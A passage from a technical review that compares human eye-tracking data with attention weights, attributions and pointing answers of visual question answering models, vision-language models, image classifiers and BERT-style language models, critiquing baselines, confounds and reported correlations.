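A model might match human gaze poorly overall and still answer better on the questions where it matches gaze well. Averages over the whole dataset can hide this link, so *VQA-MHUG* tested for it with an ordinal logistic regression, which predicts an outcome with ordered levels. The outcome was the score for each answer, which depends on how many of ten annotators gave the same one. The predictors were the model's agreement with gaze on the question, its agreement with gaze on the image, and the interaction of the two.

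Agreement on the question predicted better answers for all five models, with t-values (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) ranging in size from 2.20 for BAN to 5.50 for the region version of MCAN. Agreement on the image had a clear effect for the grid version of MCAN (8.32) and for BAN (3.62), but none for MFB or the region version of MCAN. Pythia's 1.83 is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. The grid version of MCAN had the lowest average agreement on the image but the strongest link between that agreement and its answers.

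The researchers concluded that making attention to text more human-like would improve all five models, but the regression supports only a much weaker claim.

The effect is small, and with about 3,900 questions, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. Dividing t by the square root of the number of questions gives a rough equivalent correlation of 0.04 for BAN and 0.09 for the region version of MCAN. Agreement on the question would then account for less than 1% of the variation in the scores.

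The other problem is that easy questions could produce both the agreement and the right answers. For "What colour is the bus?", people and models will probably both attend mostly to "colour" and "bus", and the answer is easy to see. For "What is the child digging around in?", the important words are less obvious and the answer is harder to find. Across many questions, agreement and accuracy would rise and fall together even if changing the model's attention had no effect on its answers. The regression doesn't control for question length, type or difficulty, although the researchers had already labelled every question with a type and a difficulty score. Comparing only questions of the same type and length would have been a simple first check.

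The comparison between models doesn't support the claim either. Pythia and BAN differ the most in how closely their attention to the question matches human gaze, but their accuracy differs by less than 0.1 points.

Some of the same researchers later tested the idea directly. Sood and colleagues adjusted the first layer of question attention in the grid version of MCAN, using weights from a separate model that predicts human reading. Accuracy rose from 73.65% to 73.77% on the VQA v2.0 test set and from 70.06% to 70.09% on the validation set. Adding predicted gaze on the image gave 73.98% and 70.28%, and the gain was larger for questions of seven words or more. Human-like reading may therefore help a little, but by itself it made almost no difference. Even this small gain is hard to attribute to human-likeness, because the reading model kept learning during VQA training and could drift away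 from human reading patterns.

A study of a current model also found that closer agreement with gaze didn't always come with higher accuracy. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B to name points in the image as they reason. One version learned from examples with a reasoning step for every human fixation. Its agreement with gaze rose from the original model's 0.46 bits per fixation to 1.04, but its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose only from 55.5% to 55.9%. Another version, trained on examples that used the fixations only as suggestions, reached 0.84 bits and 65.3%. The agreement scores are based on the points the model names rather than its attention weights, so the study doesn't directly retest the 2021 claim. Together, these results still make it likely that much of the link in VQA-MHUG comes from the questions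 themselves.

### Scoring gaze by the objects a question requires

AiR-D allows a comparison that depends less on how easy a question is, because people often disagreed about the answer to the same question. *AiR* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2020) introduced the dataset, and *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2022) extended the analysis. Twenty people wearing a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker read a question, saw the image for three seconds, and then saw the question again and answered it. The researchers selected 1,422 questions about 987 images, all of which require a search because the relevant objects cover at most 4% of the picture. People answered correctly 77.6% of the time, and 934 questions received both right and wrong answers.

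The questions come from GQA, a dataset that lists the objects in each image and breaks each question down into steps. For "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", one has to find the jeans, then the girl wearing them, then the bag to her left. The score, called AiR-E, adapts normalised scanpath saliency to measure how strongly an attention map highlights the objects needed at each step:

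1. Standardise the map as for scanpath saliency.
2. Average the result inside the box around each relevant object.
3. If the step needs any one of several objects, take the highest of these averages. If it needs several groups of objects, as a comparison does, take the highest in each group and average over the groups.

If a map has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its average inside the bag's box is 0.5, the bag scores 3. Zero is again chance level. People and models can both score badly, because the score doesn't treat human gaze as the standard the way a correlation with gaze does.

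The table gives the scores for four kinds of step. The model is UpDown, a VQA model from 2018, with one version that weights object boxes and another that weights grid cells.

| Attention map | Read off a property | Find by relation | Compare | Check a property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 4.17 | 3.58 | 2.72 | 3.58 |
| People who answered wrongly | 2.03 | 2.38 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
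| UpDown, object boxes | 3.24 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 2.09 |
| UpDown, grid cells | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0.14 |

People who answered correctly had looked much more at the relevant objects. Some of the gap may be an artefact. Wrong answers are fewer, so their maps combine fewer people and are patchier, which tends to lower the score. Also, 479 questions have no wrong answers, so the two rows may not cover quite the same questions. But these two effects alone probably don't explain a halving of the score, as in the first column. Chen, Jiang and Zhao (2021), in *Predicting Human Scanpaths in Visual Question Answering*, later trained a model that generates different gaze paths for right and wrong answers.

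UpDown's attention scores about as well as that of people who answered wrongly when the model uses object boxes, but close to zero when it uses grid cells. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in two other models, including MFB. Yet the grid version's answers are not correspondingly worse. On questions with a comparison, it gave the correct answer an average score of 0.520, against 0.547 for the version with boxes. Evidently, a grid model can use the relevant objects even when its attention map misses them almost completely, which fits the results for the two versions of MCAN.

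Attending to the right object doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When the step was to read a property such as a colour, the version with boxes attended to the right object far more than the people who answered wrongly did, but its average score for the correct answer was only 0.287. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model found the object but failed to recognise its properties. Depending on the type of step, the correlation across questions between AiR-E and correct answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.33 for people and from −0.17 to 0.24 for the version of UpDown with grid cells.

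### What people look at first, and what they look at whatever the question

In the first of the three seconds, people look mostly at the centre. In the next, they move to the objects needed for the early steps, such as the jeans. In the last, people who go on to answer correctly turn to the objects needed for the later steps, such as the bag, while the gaze of the others becomes less accurate. Models that produce several attention maps in a row showed no such progression, and their maps concentrated from the start on the objects for the third or fourth step. A model receives all the objects at once, so it may not need to search for them one by one, as people do.

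AiR-D also shows how much of a gaze map does not depend on the question. For the 299 images with at least two questions, Chen and colleagues compared the maps that people produced for different questions about the same image. The correlation between these maps was 0.709 overall, and it fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third.

This is a demanding baseline for the VQA-MHUG results. All five models scored between 0.51 and 0.60, so a human map made for the wrong question might well have matched people better than any of them. The AiR-D maps combine up to 20 people each and cover different images, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a rank correlation of 0.6 with gaze is no evidence that the question guided a model's attention. It would help to compare models only with the last second of gaze, when the question has the most influence.

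### Replacing a model's attention

To test whether attention affects the answers, Chen and colleagues replaced UpDown's attention weights and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. Random weights lowered accuracy by 7.39 points, while weights placed on the objects that the question requires raised it by 8.00 points.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the correlations, because the questions and the model stayed the same. But the ideal weights came from GQA's annotations rather than from gaze. They also gave the model part of the solution, since identifying the jeans, the girl and the bag as the relevant objects requires working out what the question refers to. The experiment shows that attending to the right evidence helps UpDown, but not whether attending to it as humans do would help.

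Several individual answers were right despite poor attention. In one case, the model could rely on bowls rarely being made of paper. In another, it attended to the wrong boys, who also weren't wearing glasses. The opposite also occurred, as when a model attended to a policeman but still described him wrongly.

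## Vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 compared with people viewing scenes

The VQA networks of 2016 to 2020 had only a few sets of attention weights over the image, so it was fairly clear which ones to compare with human gaze. Current vision-language models have hundreds of sets, and researchers can also ask the models where people would look. Studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore use "attention" for three different measurements, and a high score means something different for each.

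### Weights, attributions and answers

Some studies use attention weights from the model's layers. Each layer of a transformer has several parts called heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. Molmo 7B-D, an openly available vision-language model, has 28 layers with 28 heads each, which makes 784 possible maps, so researchers have to average them or choose one. Other studies compute attributions. In the rest, researchers ask the model for a list of points in the image and make a map from its answer.

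For the umbrella photograph, the three maps could all differ. An attention head might give most of its weight to an empty patch of pavement, as with the sink tokens described earlier. The attribution map for the word "red" might highlight the umbrella. If a researcher asked where people would look, the model might list the faces in the crowd. That answer would be a prediction about people, and the model could have learned from training data that faces attract attention even if it doesn't use them to name the umbrella's colour.

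*Through the Looking Glass*, a review of eye tracking as a benchmark for language models, warns against equating attention weights with gaze. The weights are part of a computation, while eye movements also depend on the limits of eyesight and how the eye muscles work. According to the review, similar attention and gaze maps can suggest a similar structure but don't show that the same mechanism produced them.

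### Captioning models and the image centre

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) measured attention weights and recorded the eye movements of 49 students looking at 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In the describing task, 22 students described the whole scene. In the social task, the other 27 picked a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

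The researchers also trained four small captioning models on the same two tasks. Each model has an encoder, which turns the image into a grid of 196 patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption and reweights the patches for each word. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT). The decoder was either an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, or a transformer. All four models were trained on the same captions with the same settings, so that differences in their agreement with gaze would come from the architecture. However, the two kinds of decoder also differ in size and depth.

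The score is the rank correlation between a model's map and each viewer's map, averaged over viewers and images. Maps from two people doing the same task correlated at 0.248 for the description task and 0.272 for the social task. Christian and colleagues call these figures the human upper bound and express the other scores as percentages of them. They also tested two larger pretrained models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. For these two and for the transformer decoders, they used the single attention head that matched gaze best, choosing it on images they did not use for scoring.

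| Map compared with gaze | Describing | Describing, beyond centre | Social | Social, beyond centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| ViT with LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| CNN with transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| ViT with transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |
| Image centre | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
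| Outlines of people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |
| Edges | 80% | 66% | 67% | 53% |
| Spectral residual | 77% | 72% | 68% | 60% |

The best trained model reached 89% in both tasks, but simple predictors did better. The map of the image centre reached 94% in the describing task, although it is the average of all viewers' fixations on the other 199 photographs and contains nothing about the photograph being scored. In the social task, a map that marks only the people in the picture reached 98%. It comes from outlines that human annotators drew and doesn't indicate what anyone is doing.

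As with the VQA-HAT maps, a map can score higher than the agreement between two people. By the same rough calculation, a perfect map of average gaze would correlate with a single viewer's gaze at √0.248 ≈ 0.50 when the viewer is describing the scene. The centre map's score of 0.233 is 94% of the upper bound based on agreement between two people, but less than half of this estimated maximum.

Christian and colleagues calculated partial correlations to control for the centre map, and recalculated the human upper bound in the same way. The 2016 check on VQA-HAT had not used partial correlations. The four trained models reached 36% to 63% of the recalculated bound in the describing task and 52% to 68% in the social task, so their maps contain information about the particular image. GBVS, a classic saliency model, fell from 92% to 21% of the human bound in the describing task because its maps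 were almost identical to the centre map.

Some of the remaining agreement may come from simple visual features. In the describing task, a map of edges kept 66%, more than any of the trained models. Spectral residual, a formula from 2007 that marks unusual texture, kept 72%. These leads may be partly artificial, because the researchers blurred the simple maps by whatever amount gave the best score but left the models' maps unblurred. Blurring would have raised the models' original scores by 3.5 to 14.4 points. Still, the trained models probably don't predict gaze much better than edges do when people describe a scene.

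The two models with LSTM decoders matched gaze best, but their maps were almost flat. Human gaze was about as concentrated as if viewers had divided their time equally among 18 patches in the social task or 26 in the describing task. The equivalent figure for the LSTM models was about 195 of the 196 patches. Rank correlation doesn't reflect this difference, because tiny differences in weight can set the order of the patches. Averaging the weights over all the words of a caption also flattens the maps, but the transformer decoders' maps were averaged the same way and had equivalent figures of 91 to 148 patches.

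The LSTM models' maps also changed less between the two tasks than people's did, with a correlation of about 0.75 between tasks, compared with 0.66 for the average human maps and 0.35 for the transformer decoders. Which decoder is more like a person therefore depends on whether the comparison uses the order of the patches, the concentration of the map or how much it changes between tasks.

Molmo reached 89% of the upper bound in the describing task and 78% in the social task, more than any trained model. Its maps also resembled edge maps more than any other model's did, though edges alone reached a much lower share of the upper bound. One of Molmo's 784 heads therefore weights the image somewhat as people look at it. It is unknown whether Molmo's descriptions depend on that head, because Christian and colleagues ran no faithfulness test, such as switching the head off and checking whether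 the descriptions changed.

### The same scenes with two different goals

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, mainly measured the answers of two openly available models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Neither was specially trained on gaze. The human data came from two earlier experiments on the same 4,887 scenes. In one, ten people searched for a named object, such as a bottle. In the other, which Zhang calls free viewing, ten different people viewed each scene for five seconds to prepare for a memory test.

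Zhang gave the models similar instructions. For search, a model had to point to the object if the object was clearly visible, and otherwise to every place it would check. For free viewing, it had to point to where it would naturally look to remember the scene. Each model answered each instruction 20 times per scene. Zhang kept up to five points from each answer and blurred them into a map. Zhang then compared this map with both human maps using Pearson correlation, which compares the values of two maps rather than their order.

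| Model, instruction and scenes | Correlation with human search | Correlation with human free viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, search, object present | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, free viewing, object present | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, search, object present | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Gemma, free viewing, object present | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Qwen, search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, free viewing, object absent | 0.35 | 0.48 |
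| Gemma, search, object absent | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, free viewing, object absent | 0.27 | 0.42 |

In every row, the model's map more closely matches the gaze of people who had the same goal. This is stronger evidence than a single high correlation, which could come from centre bias or from objects that attract attention whatever the task.

Suppose a model ignored its instructions and always produced a blob in the centre. The blob might correlate at 0.3 with search gaze and 0.4 with free-viewing gaze. Subtracting the correlation for the other task from the correlation for the instructed task would then give 0.1 when the instruction was free viewing and −0.1 when it was search. These differences sum to zero, as they would for any map that stays the same. For Qwen on scenes containing the object, the sum is (0.73 − 0.15) + (0.48 − 0.35) = 0.71, so its map must have changed with the instruction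 in a way that resembles the change in people's gaze.

The test doesn't remove centre bias completely. People looked nearer the centre in free viewing than in search, and the models' points clustered there only in free viewing. A model that only switched from a central blob to a more scattered map when told to search could get a small positive sum. This can't explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.15, but it might explain part of the smaller advantage of 0.12 to 0.15 in free viewing. Zhang analysed centre bias separately and did not include a central map as a baseline.

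Much of the 0.73 may show only that both people and Qwen can find a stop sign. The 2,413 scenes without the object are a stricter test because a model has to point to places where the object might plausibly be. In one scene, a buffet table without a bottle, Qwen's suggested locations were behind the stacked plates, beside an umbrella stand and on the grass behind. The earlier researchers had chosen scenes that suited the object, such as a kitchen for a sink, so people couldn't tell from the type of room alone that the object was absent.

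The sum of the two advantages fell to 0.39 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemma on these scenes, still well above zero. The models appear to have learned something about where objects usually are, but some of the agreement could come from a more general tendency, such as pointing to tables and shelves whatever the object. Comparing a model's map for "bottle" with the gaze of people searching the same scene for a fork would help to distinguish these explanations.

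Zhang also subtracted each free-viewing map from the search map for the same scene. This cancels anything the two maps share, such as an equal amount of centre bias, and shows which areas gained or lost attention when the goal changed. The models' difference maps correlated with the human ones at 0.53 and 0.49 when the object was present, and at 0.31 and 0.25 when it was absent.

Without a human agreement score, it is hard to know how high the correlations could go, but an earlier study of the same dataset gives some idea. DeepGaze II, a saliency model trained on fixations made without a search task, scored 0.24 for search with the object present, 0.30 with it absent and 0.46 for free viewing. A model trained on fixations from these same searchers and viewers scored 0.68, 0.54 and 0.59. Qwen, which had no such training, did slightly better than the trained model when the object was present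 and worse in the other two conditions.

The models' attention weights gave weaker results than their answers. Zhang chose the layers that best matched human gaze on 54 pilot images and removed two corners of the map where attention sinks occur. Both models' weights still matched human gaze better when the model and the people had the same goal. But when Qwen searched for an absent object, its weights correlated with search gaze at 0.21 and with free-viewing gaze at 0.15. The correlations for its answers were 0.45 and 0.19. Qwen can evidently point to sensible places even when the chosen attention weights barely distinguish the two goals.

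In search, the order of the model's points was almost unrelated to the order of people's fixations. Qwen often concluded first that the object was absent and then listed places where it might have been, whereas people look at places in turn to find out whether it is there. Qwen's written reasoning also discussed the target more in search and striking things more in free viewing. Zhang notes that such reasoning may not reflect the model's computation, and the study doesn't test whether the places a model names affect its decision about the object.

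### One picture and two verbs

Varying the words while keeping the picture fixed also works for attributions. Altmann and Kamide (1999) showed people simple scenes while they listened to a sentence. One scene contained a boy, a cake, a toy train and a ball. When people heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before hearing the word "cake". When they heard "The boy will move", they had no reason to prefer the cake, because he could move any of the objects.

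In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) looked for this pattern in CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image. Their attribution method divides the score into contributions from each pair of word and image patch. A pair's contribution depends on how far the word and the patch each differ from an uninformative reference input, and on how strongly the two differences together affect the score. Adding up each patch's contributions over the words heard so far gives a map of the image for each point in the sentence. CLIP's text encoder doesn't use later words when it processes a word, so "cake" can't influence the map for "The boy will eat".

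They discarded negative contributions, scaled the rest to add up to 1, and measured how much the target object's share exceeded the average share of the other objects. Across four versions of CLIP and all 18 original scenes, this gap was 0.267 larger with a verb like "eat" than with a verb like "move" before the sentence named the target. After the sentence named it, the verb's effect was only 0.033 and no longer statistically significant.

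Centre bias can't produce this result, because the cake is in the same place for both verbs. A saliency baseline would give identical maps for the two sentences. A baseline using only CLIP's text encoder showed a weak trend in the same direction, so the verb alone provides some of the information.

Shankar and colleagues compared the pattern of the maps with the published human finding, but did not score the maps against individual gaze recordings or measure how well people agree with one another. They left out a fifth version of CLIP because its attributions for the target were already negative when the verb began. The effect of the verb was significantly smaller at the noun than before it in only one of the four remaining versions, although 18 scenes give little statistical power to detect this difference in a single model.

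CLIP may simply have learned to associate "eat" with pictures of cake. Shankar and colleagues accept this, but point out that the original experiment can't exclude the same explanation for people. They suggest comparing two edible objects, only one of which is strongly associated with the verb. The contributions add up approximately to CLIP's score because of how the method works, so their sum isn't evidence of faithfulness. The study doesn't test whether removing the cake lowers the score as much as the attributions imply.

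### Asking GPT-4o where people look

In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) also measured answers, but did not change the goal. Ten students wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other places for ten seconds each. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to predict where people would look, and turned the 20 to 25 points it gave for each picture into a map.

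The maps correlated with the average human map at 0.515. The correlation was 0.571 for Gemini Pro, 0.514 for Gemini Flash and 0.425 for Claude. Wang and Vallejo conclude that such models can identify the regions people look at without training on eye-tracking data. But their prompt included much of what researchers already know about gaze. They instructed the models to apply a mild centre bias and give priority to faces, people, vehicles, hazards and readable text. The study is therefore partly a test of whether the models can find these things and follow instructions.

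Wang and Vallejo did not include an essential baseline, a blob at the centre of the image. GPT-4o's normalised scanpath saliency was 0.99 in their study, while a central blob scored 0.92 on the MIT300 photographs. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Wang and Vallejo averaged over every pixel with enough gaze rather than over individual fixations. They also report no score for agreement among the ten viewers and no faithfulness test.

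The study also doesn't show that the models judge danger as people do, although Wang and Vallejo call the maps "risk heatmaps". The students expected to choose their favourite and least favourite pictures and weren't looking for hazards, and the pictures had no risk labels. For future work, Wang and Vallejo suggest a controlled test that shows the same street with and without a hazard.

### Classifiers of birds, X-rays and faces

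*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared human gaze with attributions from three kinds of image classifier: ResNet-50 (a CNN), a vision transformer, and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches in sequence and carries a running summary from one to the next. These classifiers output only a category, so they are not vision-language models. The images were chest X-rays and pictures of birds and faces.

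For bird photographs, the ResNet's maps had the highest Pearson correlation with gaze, at 0.69 to 0.74 depending on the attribution method. The fully trained vision transformer scored 0.60 and Vision Mamba 0.13. Bird photographs usually show one bird near the middle, so a map that only highlighted the center might also have scored well, but the researchers didn't include one. Each architecture also had its own attribution methods, so the differences in score between architectures could come from the classifier, the method or both.

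The results on 107 test X-rays depend even more on the details. Jensen-Shannon similarity is 1 minus the divergence introduced earlier, so a value of 1 means the maps are identical.

| Classifier and attribution method | Accuracy | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.545 | 0.152 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.737 | 0.352 |
| Vision transformer, fully trained | 81.3% | 0.482 | 0.162 |
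| Vision transformer, mostly frozen | 73.8% | 0.653 | −0.043 |
| Vision Mamba | 63.6% | 0.821 | −0.011 |

The first two rows show the same network with two attribution methods. For the fourth, the researchers froze nearly all of the transformer's original weights and trained little more than its final layer. Stefani and colleagues write that this version comes closer to human gaze but classifies less accurately. However, its Pearson correlation with gaze is lower than that of the fully trained version.

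Vision Mamba has the highest similarity to human gaze but a correlation of about zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this as a map that covers the right region but has the wrong intensities within it. Another possibility is that Vision Mamba's maps score well because both they and the gaze maps are spread out. If gaze is three times as dense in one half of a picture as in the other, a completely flat map has a Jensen-Shannon similarity of about 0.95 with it, although a flat map gives no information about location. Including a uniform map as a baseline would have helped to decide between these explanations.

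The X-ray gaze data came from a single radiologist, so agreement between experts can't be measured. The face data came from 20 people viewing freely, whereas the classifiers had to name an emotion. People looked mostly at the nose and eyes, while the ResNet's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. Using the mouth and cheeks could be a sensible way to recognise a smile. Stefani and colleagues didn't remove the highlighted regions to test whether the classifications depended on them.

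### Self-supervised transformers and video

The 2025 Asia Research News press release *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision* describes a study that compared attention weights with the gaze of people watching video clips. In the study, *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) tested six vision transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers. Half had learned to classify labelled images, and half had learned without labels through a method called DINO.

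For each head, the researchers found the patch with the highest attention weight and measured its distance from where people looked. In the 12-layer DINO model, heads whose peak attention was close to human gaze appeared in layers 9 and 10. In a scene of two children talking, people looked mostly at the face of the child on the right. The DINO model's attention also peaked there, while the peaks of the model trained with labels were scattered.

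The contrast suggests that the way a network learns can matter as much as its architecture. But only some of the DINO heads resembled gaze. Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the heads into three groups, which focused on the centres of figures (such as faces), whole figures and the background. The same network would look much less human if judged by a head from the background group. Using only the peak also hides how the rest of the weight is distributed.

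The press release mentions no centre baseline, no score for agreement between viewers and no faithfulness test. A centre baseline would matter because film-makers often place faces near the middle of the frame. Comparing the two training methods on the same clips helps somewhat, but DINO might also make attention more central.

*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) tested whether DINO's attention maps are useful for choosing which parts of an image a classifier should see. They worked better overall than maps from UNISAL, a model that is trained on human fixations and imitates human gaze more closely, though DINO's maps also used more of the image. UNISAL's maps tend to have a single smooth peak, while DINO's heads can pick out several separate regions.

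## Reading sentences: gradient saliency, attention and word length

Readers divide their reading time among the words in a sentence. Comparing each word's share with a language model requires one score per word from the model, such as gradient saliency or attention. A 2021 study found that gradient saliency matched human reading well and attention hardly matched it at all. Later studies found that some attention scores do just as well, but word length alone does better than most of these scores.

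### Getting a score for each word

Most of these studies use BERT, a 2018 language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Researchers calculate a word's attention score in a given layer by averaging the attention weights over the layer's heads, then averaging the attention the word receives from all the words in the sentence. The choice of layer matters because the vectors in later layers mix information from several words, as with MCAN's attention to the question.

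Gradient saliency doesn't use the attention weights. Hollenstein and Beinborn hide one word, let BERT guess it, and measure how strongly BERT's score for the correct word reacts to a slight change in each input word. For hidden word i and input word j, the saliency is

s_ij = ‖∇_(x_j) f_(t_i)(X_i)‖₂

Here X_i is the sentence with word i hidden, f_(t_i) is BERT's score for the correct word t_i before conversion to a probability, and x_j is the vector for word j. The gradient ∇ lists how fast the score changes with each number in x_j, and the double bars denote its length as a vector. Hollenstein and Beinborn hide each word in turn and add up s_ij over all i to get the importance of word j. "The soundtrack alone is worth the price of admission" takes nine rounds. When "price" is hidden, "admission" probably influences the guess a lot and the first "The" very little.

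A word therefore scores high if it helps BERT predict the words of the sentence. People instead spend longer reading words that are long, rare or unexpected, whether or not those words help to predict others.

Attention flow traces attention from the top layer back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat the network as a system of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights. Each layer also adds a word's old vector to what the word takes in from the others, so they reserve half of the capacity for the old vector. The capacities become A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where W is the table of attention weights and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

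In an invented example, a two-layer model reads "dogs chase cats", and we want to know how much of each input word can reach the top-layer vector for "cats". In the second layer, the attention weights from "cats" to the three words are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Halving these weights and then adding 0.5 for "cats" itself gives capacities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows these next to the first layer's capacities.

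| Vector in the middle | Capacity to "cats" at the top | Capacity from input "dogs" | Capacity from input "chase" | Capacity from input "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| chase | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| cats | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. From the input "dogs", at most 0.1 can flow through the first middle vector, 0.3 through the second and 0.2 through the third, for a total of 0.6. The totals are 0.5 for "chase" (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1) and 0.7 for "cats" (0.1 + 0 + 0.6). Last-layer attention ranks "chase" highest, but flow ranks it lowest, partly because the middle vector for "chase" already contained a lot of information from "dogs". In deeper networks several paths share a pipe, so researchers need a maximum-flow algorithm instead of simple addition.

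Abnar and Zuidema checked these scores against the model's behaviour. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the prediction changed. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.29 with last-layer attention, 0.69 with first-layer attention and 0.70 with flow from the last layer. Flow had a much smaller advantage over last-layer attention in DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, when it judged the sentiment of a text. For that model they compared the scores with gradients, and the correlation was 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.14 for flow.

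### From word pieces to words

People read words, but language models often split a long or rare word into pieces and score each piece separately. Suppose a model splits "defenestrated" into three pieces with scores of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08. *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) would add them to get a word score of 0.24. *Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (Bensemann, Peng and colleagues, 2022) would average them to get 0.08. *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks* (Mouratidi and Poesio, 2025) would use the highest score for attention, 0.10.

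Adding the scores of a word's pieces makes sense if each score is a share of attention, since all the pieces belong to the word. But it also raises the scores of long, rare words, which people spend more time on. Some of the agreement with gaze could then come from how the model splits words.

### The first result and its revision

Hollenstein and Beinborn compared BERT and two smaller variants with human readers in two eye-tracking datasets. In GECO, 14 native English speakers read a whole Agatha Christie novel. In ZuCo, 30 native speakers read separate sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. For each sentence, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the model's scores and relative fixation duration, averaged over readers, and then averaged the correlations over 4,926 sentences from GECO and 924 from ZuCo.

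| Model and score | GECO | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, saliency | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| DistilBERT, saliency | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| ALBERT, saliency | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT, last-layer attention | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ALBERT, last-layer attention | 0.26 | 0.37 |

They concluded that human reading patterns correlate strongly with saliency and not with attention, and suggested that saliency might be the more "cognitively plausible" way to interpret language models. Content words were more important than function words such as "the" both for the readers and in BERT's saliency scores, but the difference was larger in BERT's scores.

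The results varied a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 0.39 in GECO and 0.22 in ZuCo, so Hollenstein and Beinborn disregard the small differences between the three models. Part of the variation is probably noise, since GECO sentences average fewer than 13 words. The novel's readers could also draw on earlier sentences, which made the name "Sherlock Holmes" easier to read the second time, but the models processed every sentence on its own.

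Morger and colleagues, including Hollenstein and Beinborn, extended the comparison to four languages and two more scores, first-layer attention and attention flow. They used ZuCo, the English and Dutch versions of GECO, a set of German textbook passages and a set of Russian sentences. The best scores correlated with human gaze at about 0.5 for Russian and both versions of GECO, and at about 0.8 for German. Last-layer attention again correlated weakly, but first-layer attention and attention flow mostly did almost as well as saliency. In the BERT models trained on a single language, they matched saliency on ZuCo and the German texts.

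So the poor 2021 result applies to last-layer attention rather than to attention in general. First-layer attention may do well because the vectors there still represent single words, so the weights can reflect simple properties such as word frequency. But Morger and colleagues stress that the correlations don't show whether a score is faithful to the model.

Bensemann and colleagues tested 31 versions of 11 models on six datasets. The first layer matched reading times best in 66% of cases, and in the rest it scored an average of only 0.055 below the best layer. BERT's first layer reached 0.82 on GECO and 0.72 on ordinary reading in ZuCo. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer on more text, reached 0.71 and 0.54. The number of parameters made no clear difference, and most of the newer related models that beat BERT on language benchmarks matched reading times less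 well.

The correlation of 0.82 reported by Bensemann and colleagues isn't comparable with the 0.5 that Morger and colleagues found for the same novel. Bensemann and colleagues converted reading times and attention into shares of each sentence's total, then calculated one correlation across the words of all sentences. The average share is 0.2 in a five-word sentence and 0.02 in a 50-word sentence, for readers and models alike. A model that gave every word in a sentence the same weight would therefore get a positive score without identifying which words people look at. The researchers removed one-word sentences, where both shares are always 1, but the problem also affects two- and three-word sentences.

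Their own check suggests the effect is large. When they calculated shares within paragraphs instead of sentences, many correlations became much weaker. On the film-plot texts from the earlier XLNet study, the correlation for the model's last layer fell from 0.43 and 0.33 in the two parts of the data to values that were no longer statistically significant.

### How much of the match is word length?

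Hollenstein and Beinborn calculated correlations within each sentence, which avoids the pooling problem but does not remove the effect of word length. Longer words take longer to read and also tend to get higher saliency scores. The first five rows of the table are averages over sentences.

| Rank correlation between | GECO | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time and BERT saliency | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Reading time and word length | 0.69 | 0.75 |
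| BERT saliency and word length | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Reading time and word frequency | −0.36 | −0.52 |
| BERT saliency and word frequency | −0.48 | −0.65 |
| Reading time and BERT saliency, with length held constant (illustration) | 0.17 | 0.30 |

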